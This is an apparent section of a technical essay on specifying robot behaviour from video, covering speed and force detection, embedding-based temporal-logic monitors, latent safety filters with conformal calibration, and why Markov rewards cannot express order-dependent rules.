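Playback speed allows a cleaner test than adverbs because a program can change it without changing anything else in the clip. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) showed two copies of a clip at once, either at the same speed or with one up to four times as fast as the other. The task was to say whether one copy was faster than the other, slower or the same speed, so guessing would score 33%.

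The researchers compared two kinds of encoder. SigLIP, like CLIP, was trained on captioned images and encodes each frame separately. Meta's V-JEPA was trained on video without captions, by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of a clip. To find out what the embeddings contain, they trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that leaves the encoder unchanged. The probe was correct 87% of the time with V-JEPA's embeddings and 36% with SigLIP's.

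Kim and colleagues then attached a language model to V-JEPA and trained the combined model on the usual captions and questions. Its answers about speed were at chance, 34%, although a probe could still read the speed with 84% accuracy from the data that entered the language model. When the researchers changed the speeds, the model gave the same answer in 89% of cases. Captions and ordinary questions rarely depend on speed, so the model had not learned to use it. The researchers then added clips that were reversed, mirrored, re-timed or otherwise altered, with questions whose answers followed from the alteration. These made up about 6% of the training examples, and accuracy rose to 93%.

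Learning about time in general did not produce the improvement. When the added questions asked only whether a clip ran forwards or backwards, accuracy on speed questions from other benchmarks stayed at 33%, compared with 65% for the full set of alterations. Teaching a model about speed may therefore do little to improve its judgment of gentleness. The method also can't be applied directly to gentleness, because a program can double the speed of a clip, but no comparable edit turns a firm grip into a gentle one.

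ViCLIP, the encoder behind MVR's gait scores, did worse than SigLIP and V-JEPA on a related test of telling a clip from its half-speed version. A probe scored 70% with ViCLIP, 74% with SigLIP and 81% to 85% with two sizes of V-JEPA, where guessing would score 50%. These probes used the encoder's detailed output for separate parts of the clip. A goal score typically uses a single embedding pooled from that output, which can't contain more information and may contain less. It also takes the cosine over the whole embedding, whereas a probe can pick out the one direction that encodes speed. So 70% probably overstates how much a ViCLIP score responds to speed.

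It is harder to judge the speed of a single clip with nothing to compare it to. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Fast and Slow*, trained a network $f$ to estimate how much somebody had sped up or slowed down a video $V$. They mostly lacked the true speeds, so they used the fact that playing a clip $k$ times as fast should multiply the estimate by $k$:

$$\big[\log f(V^{k}) - \log\big(k \cdot f(V)\big)\big]^2$$

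Here $V^k$ is the accelerated clip. This loss determines only the ratios between speeds, so a small set of videos with known speeds supplied the scale. The rank correlation between estimated and true speeds was 0.71 for the network, 0.78 for human experts and 0.31 for a general video language model. The typical error was a factor of 1.9 for the network, 1.6 for the experts and 4.8 for the language model. Even the experts' estimates would be too inaccurate to enforce a limit such as "no more than 20% faster than the demonstration".

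A robot's designer rarely has to estimate playback speed, because the camera's frame rate is known. Joint sensors measure the arm's own speed directly, but the robot needs video to measure the speed of other things, such as soup sloshing in a bowl.

Jerkiness is more difficult to get from images. Jerk, in the technical sense, is the rate at which acceleration changes. Suppose a tracking program locates the gripper in each frame with an error of $\sigma = 1$ mm, and frames are $h = 1/30$ of a second apart. Speed comes from the difference between two positions, and jerk from a combination of four, so independent errors grow to

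$$\sigma_{\text{speed}} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{h} \approx 0.04 \text{ m/s}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{jerk}} = \frac{\sqrt{20}\,\sigma}{h^3} \approx 120 \text{ m/s}^3$$

A smooth 30 cm movement that takes one second has a top speed of about 0.56 m/s and a peak jerk of about 18 m/s³. The speed is well above the error in estimates from video, but the jerk is smaller than the error. Averaging over more frames reduces the noise but also smooths away short jolts. A large jolt that shakes the arm or spills the soup would still be obvious.

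### Force

The argument about the two robots and the lid also applies to whole videos. Suppose two robots pick up the same ceramic mug along the same path, one gripping it with 5 newtons of force and the other with 50. If every frame matches, no encoder can tell the two videos apart.

Whether the frames match depends on stiffness. A force $F$ shifts a surface of stiffness $k$ by about $F/k$. An extra 5 newtons moves a soft rubber finger with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m by 5 mm, which is about ten pixels if the image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers one metre. The same force moves the surface of a mug with a stiffness of a million N/m by 0.005 mm, or about a hundredth of a pixel.

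Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force*, used a soft gripper to make force visible on camera. Its 3D-printed fingers have internal ribs that bend under load, and a camera on the wrist films them. For calibration, they pressed the fingers against 19 differently shaped shells mounted on a force sensor and recorded 47.5 minutes of paired images and forces. A program reduces each image to the edges of the fingers, and a network estimates the force from those edges. On three test recordings the average error was 0.91 newtons, roughly the weight of a 90-gram object, compared with 4.20 newtons when the force was estimated from the gripper's motor current.

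They then used the network to add force estimates to 40 demonstrations of each task, including picking berries and grasping an empty drinks can. A policy trained on these demonstrations proposes 32 actions at each step, each paired with a force, and the robot executes the action whose force is closest to a target taken from the demonstrations. Gentleness is therefore specified as a force in newtons, and no embedding has to represent the word. An average error of 0.91 newtons may still be large for a berry, because Chen and colleagues describe the margin between holding a berry and crushing it as narrow.

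Zuo, Yang and Chua (2026), in *A Model-based Visual Contact Localization and Force Sensing System*, estimate force by combining a camera that also measures depth with a mechanical model of a soft gripper. Their estimates were off by 0.23 newtons while the grip was tightening and 0.48 newtons over the whole grasp. They chose a mechanical model partly because networks that go straight from image to force can fail in unfamiliar scenes. Both systems need a gripper that bends in full view of a camera, which an ordinary video of a stiff gripper filmed from across the table doesn't provide.

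A human demonstration has the same gap. *ForceBand* (2026) notes that human videos don't directly capture contact forces, and that estimates from vision remain ambiguous when something blocks the view or motion blurs the image. It measures the electrical activity of the forearm muscles instead. Without such a measurement, a video-level goal made from a clip of someone handling an egg doesn't specify how hard to squeeze.

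Touch sensors on the robot can supply the force information that video lacks. *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* (2026) surveys sensors that put a camera behind a soft pad in the fingertip and film the pad as it deforms. From these images, networks estimate where contact occurs, how strong it is and whether the object is starting to slip. A model trained on one sensor often works poorly on another, because individual sensors differ. Chen and colleagues add that the pads can wear out, and that force sensors for a robot's wrist can cost several thousand dollars.

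| Requirement | What an ordinary video shows | More direct measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Move slowly | Speed, if enough frames survive | Joint sensors |
| Move without jerks | Large jolts only | Joint sensors or an accelerometer |
| Don't squash the bread | The dent, once it is there | Bending of a soft gripper, or a touch sensor |
| Don't spill | The spill, if it is in view | None needed in most cases |
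| Don't grip the mug too hard | Nothing, unless it slips or breaks | Touch or force sensor |
| Don't strain the hinge | Nothing, until it bends or sags | Wrist force sensor, plus knowledge of the hinge |

A dent in the bread shows that the robot pressed too hard. The dent can be used to score a finished attempt, but it appears too late to prevent the damage.

Strain on the hinge is hard to detect even with a force sensor. Suppose a cabinet door has already reached its stop, and a robot pushes it with 20 newtons at a point 40 cm from the stop. If the hinge is 2 cm from the stop on the other side, leverage puts $20 \times 40/2 = 400$ newtons on its screws, but the sensor in the robot's wrist measures an unremarkable 20. To recognise this as rough treatment, someone would have to know where the stop is and how much force the screws can bear.

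### Is manner unobservable?

Tian and colleagues propose training reward models on more examples of bad robot behaviour. They consider the objection that the models may overlook careless behaviour because the evidence isn't in the video they receive, in which case better training wouldn't help. They grant that today's models lack force, touch, sound and temperature data. But they argue that missing senses can't fully explain why the models scored these behaviours so highly, because people judged the same behaviours accurately without feeling any forces.

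This reply is convincing for faults that people can see. If a person can tell from a clip that the lid hit the bowl, the clip contains the evidence, and a model that receives the same frames could in principle use it. The speed experiments also support the reply, since the information reached the language model but did not affect its answers. *Time Blindness* (2025) gives an extreme case, with clips whose content appears only in how things move from frame to frame. People recognised the content over 95% of the time at 20 to 30 frames per second, while the video language models of the time, including GPT-4o, scored 0%. But people's accuracy fell to 59% at 10 frames per second and to 0% at one. The reply therefore depends on the model getting about as many frames as the person did. A program that keeps eight frames of a ten-second clip may discard the evidence before the model receives it.

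The reply doesn't apply to hidden strain. Tian and colleagues took human judgments as the correct answers, so a fault that nobody noticed could not count as a mistake by the model or by the people. An evaluator who watched a robot force a cabinet door and saw it open normally would have rated the attempt a success. We can't infer how many invisible faults people missed from how well they judged visible ones. Some evaluators may also have stood near the robot and heard a knock that a silent video doesn't contain, in which case their judgments would be a weaker test of video alone.

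Video can also reveal more than people can judge from it by eye. Few people could look at a bent rubber finger and estimate the force to within a newton, but Chen and colleagues' network does so on average because it was trained on readings from a force sensor. The same approach could detect other subtle signs, such as a cabinet door flexing slightly, if they are large enough for the camera to record.

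This also limits what a model can learn from more examples of bad behaviour. If people label the clips by watching them, the model can learn to recognise spilled nuts and knocked bowls. But a clip of a robot gripping a mug too tightly would look the same as one of a gentle grip, and both would receive the same label. Force readings would correct the labels, but a model given only video still could not tell the two grips apart. The robot therefore needs a force sensor when it is being judged as well as when the model is being trained.

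## Forbidden states: a rule that holds at every moment

Contact between a lid and a bowl is visible on camera, unlike a grip that is slightly too tight. The clip scores described so far would still mostly miss the contact, because they measure resemblance to a good execution and average over the frames. To check the rule "never touch the bowl", the program instead compares every frame with a picture of what to avoid, such as the lid resting against the bowl, and scores the execution by its worst frame alone.

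Suppose four frames lie at distances of 0.62, 0.48, 0.31 and 0.55 from the forbidden picture in embedding space, and the designer has ruled out anything closer than 0.40. The margin of a frame is its distance minus this threshold:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Margin | +0.22 | +0.08 | −0.09 | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

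The average margin is positive, so a program that averaged the margins would pass this execution. The worst margin is negative because frame 3 violates the rule. Thirty more harmless frames at a distance of 0.60 would raise the average margin to about +0.19, but the worst margin would still be −0.09.

The same property makes the minimum sensitive to errors. If each harmless frame sets off a false alarm with probability $p$, independently of the others, then an execution of $n$ harmless frames is wrongly judged to break the rule with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 1\%$ and ten seconds of video at 15 frames per second, that is 78%. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and their errors tend to coincide. Still, a comparison that is right for 99% of frames may be too inaccurate for a rule that must hold in every frame.

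### Embedding Temporal Logic

Computer scientists have long written rules about sequences of events in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The usual versions need facts that are measurable at each moment, for example that the gripper is at least 5 cm from the table. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (Kapoor, Hammer et al., 2025) introduced Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), which replaces these facts with distances between embeddings, so that a designer can supply a photograph instead of a measurement. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor et al., 2026) used ETL to monitor robots while they work.

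The basic building block is a predicate, which is true when the current frame is close enough to any of a set of reference images. Let $z_t$ be the embedding of frame $t$, $Z$ the embeddings of the reference images and $d$ a distance. The predicate holds if

$$\delta(z_t) = \min_{z' \in Z} d(z_t, z') \le \epsilon$$

A designer can therefore photograph the contact from several angles, and a match with any one photograph counts.

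ETL combines predicates into longer rules using "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and "until" ($\mathbf{U}$). The rule $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ holds if $\psi$ is true at some step and $\varphi$ is true at every step before that. "Eventually $\varphi$", written $\mathbf{F}\varphi$, is short for $\text{True}\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi$. "Always $\varphi$", written $\mathbf{G}\varphi$, is short for $\neg\mathbf{F}\neg\varphi$, because $\varphi$ always holds if $\neg\varphi$ never does.

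Each rule also has a score $\rho$, which is positive when the execution satisfies the rule with room to spare. For a predicate that requires closeness the score at step $t$ is $\epsilon - \delta(z_t)$, and for one that requires distance it is $\delta(z_t) - \epsilon$, the margin in the table above. The operators combine these scores as follows:

$$\rho(\mathbf{G}\varphi) = \min_t \rho_t(\varphi), \qquad \rho(\mathbf{F}\varphi) = \max_t \rho_t(\varphi)$$

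$$\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)\big), \qquad \rho(\neg\varphi) = -\rho(\varphi)$$

"Always" takes the worst moment and "eventually" the best one. A task such as moving the lid without touching the bowl combines the two. With a goal image $z_g$ and pictures $z_{a_1}, \dots, z_{a_m}$ of what to avoid, the rule is

$$\mathbf{F}\big(d(z, z_g) \le \epsilon_g\big) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{G}\big(d(z, z_{a_i}) > \epsilon_{a_i}\big)$$

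If the four-frame execution above ends with the lid in the right place and a goal margin of +0.30, its total score is $\min(0.30, -0.09) = -0.09$. Placing the lid more precisely can't make up for the contact, as it could if the contact only subtracted points from the score.

### How well the monitors worked

Kapoor and colleagues first tested their monitors on a simulated Dubins car, a standard toy problem in which a car drives at constant speed and can only steer. They recorded 100 drives, using 40 to set the thresholds and 60 for testing. One rule forbade a circular zone in a corner of the map. The monitor detected 94% of the frames in which the car was in the zone, and 69% of the frames it flagged were correct.

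The monitor also agreed with the car's true position in 96.5% of frames. However, the three figures together imply that the car was in the zone in only about 7% of frames, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have agreed in about 93%. All of these figures count frames, whereas a drive passes or fails a "never" rule as a whole, and one false alarm is enough to fail it. The results for reaching a goal while avoiding the zone add no evidence about avoidance. They are identical to those for reaching the goal alone, because the goal and the zone are in different corners and a car at the goal is never in the zone.

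The next tests used simulated robot arms that stacked blocks, sorted them, or picked up an object and placed it. All three tasks used the F1 score, which is high only if a monitor finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. ETL averaged 0.817 over the three tasks, against 0.790 for logpZO, a method that estimates how unusual an observation is. ETL scored slightly higher than the better of the two other methods on stacking (0.897 against 0.852) and sorting (0.593 against 0.585), but lower than logpZO on picking and placing (0.961 against 0.992). With a more cautious way of setting the threshold, ETL's average was 0.789, so its advantage is small.

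Kapoor and colleagues also tested ETL on recordings of real robots, using five episodes from DROID, a large collection of recorded manipulation. ETL recognised the phases of a task with a mean F1 score of 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024. Five episodes is a very small sample, and Qwen2-VL-2B did better on the one with the most phases (0.585 against 0.531). ETL's encoder was also trained on DROID. More importantly, recognising that a robot has reached the next phase is easier than recognising a brief contact, because a phase lasts many frames and usually changes the scene visibly. These results support comparing frames with pictures, but are only weak evidence that ETL can enforce "never touch the bowl".

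### Planning with the same rule

The 2025 paper by Kapoor and colleagues used ETL to choose actions. Like the goal-image planners described earlier, their planner uses a world model to compare candidate plans, but it scores each whole predicted execution against the rule instead of only its end. It executes the first action of the best candidate, takes a new image and plans again. The penalty for a candidate is $\max(0, -\rho)$, which is zero for every candidate that satisfies the rule, so among these the planner does not favor paths that stay farther from the bowl.

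In a simulated house, the planner had to visit one room, either of two rooms, or two rooms in sequence. With straight-line distance between embeddings, it satisfied all three rules, but by margins of only 0.0008, 0.0035 and 0.0001. With cosine distance, it satisfied only the first. In a second experiment, a simulated robot had to push granules on a table into a target arrangement while avoiding eight other arrangements. With straight-line distance, the score for how close the final arrangement was to the target was almost the same with the eight forbidden arrangements (0.98) as without them (0.99). This score doesn't show whether the granules passed through a forbidden arrangement on the way, which an "always avoid" rule prohibits.

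Taking the minimum also causes a problem in planning that it doesn't cause in monitoring. Suppose the goal is too far away for any candidate to reach within the planner's horizon:

| Candidate plan | Goal margin | Avoidance margin | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the forbidden zone | −0.30 | −0.09 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Around it | −0.50 | +0.10 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The unfinished task determines both scores, so the violation doesn't affect them and the planner chooses the route through the forbidden zone. A designer can prevent this by discarding every candidate with a negative avoidance margin before comparing the rest.

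### Intervening in time

When a monitor raises the alarm at frame 3, the lid has already hit the bowl. Preventing the contact requires a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to a forbidden state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) builds such filters in the embedding space of a world model to prevent failures such as spilling the contents of a bag. A classifier trained in advance defines the failure, so the filter can't adapt if a user wants to forbid something else.

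Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user define the forbidden state with a photograph when the robot is already in use. The world model's encoder turns the photograph into an embedding $z_c$. Raw embeddings turned out to be a poor basis for comparison, so a small additional network, the projector, maps each embedding $z$ to a new one, $\tilde z$. It learns from pairs of images labelled with how similar they are in the respect that matters. For the Dubins car, the label depends on the distance between the car's positions in the two images. The margin of a state is then

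$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\cos(\tilde z, \tilde z_c)$$

and the state counts as a failure if this is at most a threshold $\delta$. With $\delta = -0.70$, for example, any frame whose projected cosine with the photograph is 0.70 or more is forbidden.

A safe-looking frame isn't enough, because a lid that swings quickly towards the bowl may be impossible to stop. The filter therefore learns a value $V$, the worst margin that will occur from now on if the robot does its best to avoid the forbidden state. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation, shown here without discounting:

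$$V(z_t; z_c) = \min\Big\{\ell(z_t; z_c),\; \max_{a} V(z_{t+1}; z_c)\Big\}$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, but this equation takes a minimum over time, so later good moments can't make up for a bad one. The maximum over actions $a$ represents the robot's best efforts. In practice, Agrawal and colleagues train with a discounted version,

$$V(z_t; z_c) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t; z_c) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z_t; z_c),\; \max_{a} V(z_{t+1}; z_c)\Big\}$$

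and raise $\gamma$ from 0.85 to 0.9999 as training proceeds. The training takes place entirely in the world model's predictions. It uses randomly chosen images from the world model's training data as constraints, which is why the filter can later accept a new photograph without further training.

While the robot works, the filter predicts the state $z'$ that the proposed action would lead to. If $V(z'; z_c) > \delta$, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy trained to keep the robot away from the forbidden state takes over. Suppose the proposed action would lead to a margin of −0.40, which is harmless in itself, but even the hardest braking from there would take the lid through margins of −0.60 and −0.75 before it moved away. Then $V = -0.75$, which is below $\delta = -0.70$, so the filter intervenes while the lid can still stop in time.

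On the simulated Dubins car, Agrawal and colleagues tested 50 constraint images and started the fallback policy from 250 positions that were truly safe. The car stayed out of the forbidden region in 92.4% of these runs, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained for a single fixed region and 98.8% for one with access to the exact position of the car and the region. Specifying the region with a photograph therefore reduced safety little, if at all, but relying on images instead of exact positions reduced it somewhat. Without the projector, the success rate fell to 83.6%, and the share of unsafe states that the filter classified as safe rose from 8.2% to 48.0%.

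The researchers also tested AnySafe on a real Franka arm that swept small objects across a table with a brush. The constraint was a photograph of the objects lying where they should not go. In 30 replays of movements that would have pushed the objects towards the forbidden region, objects came too close in fewer than 2% of states. They also compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained for its own region. When they forbade a new region between two of those regions, none of the fixed filters recognised it, but AnySafe did from a single photograph.

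The forbidden state in both experiments is a location, and the projector's training labels are positions. A photograph of a lid touching a bowl also shows the table, the lighting and the pose of the arm, and nothing in it specifies that only the contact is forbidden. To use AnySafe to forbid the contact, somebody would have to label many images with the gap between lid and bowl. Agrawal and colleagues name this need for dense labels as a limitation. ETL without a projector needs fewer labels, but the encoder's general measure of similarity has to separate contact from near contact.

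### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

Both methods depend on a threshold, which is hard to choose because a distance of 0.1 between embeddings, for example, has no obvious physical meaning. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues described choosing thresholds as an open problem. Their later paper and AnySafe both use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from examples and gives a statistical guarantee.

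Suppose a designer has $n$ recorded examples of the forbidden state and computes each one's distance to the reference picture. The designer chooses an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, sorts the distances from smallest to largest, and uses the one at position

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

as the threshold. With 40 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 37th smallest. If a new example comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined order. The probability that it falls within the threshold is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. The argument works for any encoder, because it uses only the order of the distances.

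Kapoor and colleagues apply this to whole executions. From each one they take the largest distance among the frames that truly show the state in question. The guarantee then covers every such frame of a new execution at once, with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. In AnySafe, each example is a pair of images labelled as similar, so the labels control how much space the robot leaves. When similar meant within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, respectively.

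A strict guarantee needs many examples, because $k$ can't exceed $n$. For a miss rate of 1%, the designer needs at least 99 recorded violations, and for 0.1%, at least 999. For a rule against hitting the bowl, someone would have to stage that many collisions.

The guarantee also applies only to the comparison of images, not to the learned value $V$, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that the same threshold would be right for $V$ if $V$ solved the discounted safety equation exactly, but reinforcement learning only approximates the solution. Their Dubins results show the size of this gap. They calibrated the comparison to detect 99.5% of similar pairs, yet the resulting filter classified 8.2% of unsafe states as safe.

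The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, because a threshold so large that every frame counts as forbidden would satisfy it. The encoder largely determines how many safe actions a filter has to refuse. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated ball that had to roll through a maze without touching the walls or a movable block. They calibrated every filter to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions. A filter that used the planner's own embeddings refused 30% of safe actions, and one with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels refused 16%. The planner reached the goal in 39% of the episodes where this was possible with the first filter, and in 72% with the second. Without any filter it also reached the goal in 72% of these episodes, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision.

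The 2% limit is also an average over all dangers. The planner's encoder had dropped the block from its embeddings, although it was in plain view in the images. The filter that used this encoder met the overall limit because most dangers came from the walls, but it accepted 15% of the actions that would have hit the block, compared with 3% for the filter that used the separate encoder. A designer who cares particularly about the bowl therefore has to calibrate on collisions with the bowl alone.

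Finally, the examples have to match the situations in which the robot will work. Cao and Bansal (2026) point out in *When World Models Lie* that a safety filter can itself break this match, because its interventions take the robot through recovery movements that may be absent from the calibration data.

### Faults that look like normal work

Calibration can't separate two states whose embeddings coincide. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether ETL could detect that a robot had released an object, using 15 real episodes. An open gripper looks much the same before it picks something up as after it has let go. The detector found every true release frame, but only 16% of the frames it flagged were correct. It also classified only 16% of all frames correctly, so it must have flagged nearly all of them. The researchers report that it always got the order of grasp and release right, but this means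 little because a detector that flags nearly every frame will find a release after any grasp. With this predicate, a rule such as "never let go of the glass" would report a violation before the robot had touched the glass.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian tested the same problem with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block. In each pair, the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's embeddings distinguished the two scenes in none of the pairs, and adding safety labels to the world model's training raised this to only 10%. With the separate encoder, the figure was 86%. Mootz and colleagues also prove that nothing computed from an embedding can restore information the encoder dropped, a limit that also applies to AnySafe's projector. A second encoder can recover that information only if the images contain it.

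A filter has to anticipate a forbidden state, which can require different sensors from detecting one. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With an ordinary colour camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an additional infrared camera, it always lifted the pan in time. In another task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle filled with rice. The colour camera showed a spill clearly once it had happened, but the world model could not tell from the images whether the bottle was full. For over half of the movements that caused a spill, it put the probability of a spill below 20%. With a touch sensor on the finger, it made this mistake only once.

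A filter that lacks the relevant information may show no sign of trouble. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system with a visible quantity $x_1$ and a hidden quantity $x_2$. The encoder keeps only $x_1$, which stays constant, and the world model predicts it perfectly, while $x_2$ grows without limit and makes the system increasingly dangerous. An execution that starts with $x_2 = 0$ is safe forever but produces the same embeddings and actions, so no program that reads only these can distinguish the safe execution from the dangerous one. If the hidden quantity fades by itself or has a bounded effect on safety, a large enough safety margin can cover it. Heat building up in a closed pan would be closer to the case where $x_2$ keeps growing, at least until something changes on the outside of the pan.

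### Unfamiliar views and states nobody pictured

A rule based on pictures also depends on the camera's view. Kapoor and colleagues observed in 2025 that small shifts of the camera increase the distance between embeddings. This helps a robot find its way through a house, but the lid touching the bowl may fall outside the threshold when seen from a new angle. AnySafe has a related restriction, since Agrawal and colleagues assume that the constraint image resembles something in the world model's training data, and a photograph from the user's own kitchen might not.

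Some harmful states will not be in any photograph. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show why an ordinary filter handles these badly. Their world model's training data contained no examples of a car entering a certain forbidden region. When the model predicted such a drive, it placed the car back in a safe spot, as if the car had teleported. Their filter, UNISafe, therefore treats unfamiliar situations as failures. It counts a situation as unfamiliar when several networks' predictions of the next embedding differ by more than a calibrated amount.

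In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, 41% ended in failure without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. However, UNISafe intervened in about 38% of steps and left 8% of attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues calibrate the disagreement threshold on familiar data, which guarantees a limit on how often the filter misclassifies a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not that it will detect a new danger. They also assume that no visual distractions appear.

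Networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal had a simulated car drive into a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement stayed low, and UNISafe didn't prevent a crash. Their own filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. From recent errors it computes a radius $q$ and then uses the worst value within that distance of the predicted state $\hat z$:

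$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z - \hat z\| \le q} V(z)$$

When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew, the radius widened, and the filter intervened early enough to avoid the obstacle. In a test with a real arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, the researchers delayed the camera images by ten frames. With that delay, the filter rescued twice as many of the throws that would otherwise have missed as the best of the other filters did. But Cao and Bansal stress that the method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. It needs at least one noticeable prediction error before it becomes more cautious, and a single hard knock may leave no time to adjust.

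Neither approach replaces the picture of what to avoid. If the training data contain many lids bumping into bowls, the situation is familiar, and the world model will predict the next bump confidently and with little error. A filter will therefore allow the bump unless somebody has marked it as forbidden.

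## Order and history: requirements that depend on what happened earlier

Some rules can be broken without any single picture showing it. Suppose a robot repairing a machine should turn off the power before it opens the case. The power switch is across the room, and the robot's camera never shows both the switch and the case at once. The repair needs both actions, and neither looks wrong, so the robot breaks the rule only by doing them in the wrong order. The rule "touch the vase no more than three times" is similar, because the fourth touch looks just like the first.

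Whether a rule depends on history is partly a matter of what the camera can see. If the switch were next to the case, a photograph of an open case beside a switch in the "on" position would define an ordinary forbidden state. Without such a view, neither averaging the frames nor looking for the worst one helps. Let $e_i$ be the embeddings of the $n$ frames and $m_i$ the margins by which they stay clear of a forbidden picture. For any reordering $\pi$ of the frames,

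$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} e_{\pi(i)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} e_i, \qquad \min_i m_{\pi(i)} = \min_i m_i$$

so both scores stay the same if the robot opens the case first. They can't count touches either, because one touch of four seconds and four touches of one second fill the same share of the frames.

### What a reward without memory cannot express

The usual reward in reinforcement learning, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that no Markov reward can express certain preferences over executions. In their example, which has two states and two actions, the agent should use each action exactly once.

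To make this concrete, suppose a robot takes one glove from each of two bins and should end up with a pair. Both bins contain left and right gloves, and the state records only which bin the robot is at. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the rewards at the two bins. Then

$$\big[R_1(\text{left})+\gamma R_2(\text{right})\big]+\big[R_1(\text{right})+\gamma R_2(\text{left})\big]=\big[R_1(\text{left})+\gamma R_2(\text{left})\big]+\big[R_1(\text{right})+\gamma R_2(\text{right})\big]$$

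The left side is the total return of the two executions that produce a pair, and the right side is the total return of the two that don't. Since the totals are equal, no choice of rewards can rank both good executions above both bad ones.

Another example from the same paper is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The state is the agent's position, which doesn't show the direction it came from, so the reward can't depend on that direction. Reward can't express the limit on touches for a similar reason. If zero, one, two and three touches are all equally acceptable, the penalty for a touch has to be zero, so the fourth touch has no penalty either.

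Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. However, the tasks people give robots are not random sets of policies. For a finite environment, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

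Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify the condition that a preference must meet to have a Markov reward, in addition to the usual axioms of rational choice. The value $u$ of a step $t$ followed by a continuation $h$ must have the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h), \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$$

Therefore, no first step can reverse the preference between two continuations. The repair violates this condition because opening the case is better than leaving it closed if the robot has turned off the power, but worse if it has walked past the switch.

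Without the extra condition, a reward still exists if it may depend on the whole history $h$ so far. Bowling and colleagues define it as the change in value that the new step brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

These rewards add up to the value of the whole execution, so they can represent any requirement on the order or number of events. But computing them generally requires remembering everything that has happened, which a real robot may not be able to do. Abel and colleagues also doubt that a robot could learn from such rewards, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

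### A small memory is often enough

Most rules need very little of the history. As with the lid and the bowl, a single added bit is enough for the repair, recording whether the power is off. A reward machine is a small automaton that keeps such a memory next to the robot's state. At each step, a program called the labelling function reports which relevant facts hold in the current state. The machine then updates its memory and pays a reward. For the repair it could look like this:

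| Memory | Reported fact | New memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power on | Robot pulls the switch down | Power off | 0 |
| Power on | Case opens | Rule broken, episode ends | −1 |
| Power off | Robot pushes the switch up | Power on | 0 |
| Power off | Case opens | Case open safely | +1 |

The reward now depends only on the current memory and the current fact, so ordinary reinforcement learning can use it. The same method solves the glove problem, with the memory recording which glove the robot took first.

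*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that both reward machines and temporal logic, the notation behind the rules in the previous section, can express "each exactly once" preferences like the one about the gloves. In temporal logic, the repair rule becomes "the case stays closed until the power is off." But when nothing is random, a plain temporal-logic rule can only separate policies that satisfy it from those that don't, so it can't rank three policies as good, acceptable and bad. A reward machine can rank them because it assigns numerical rewards.

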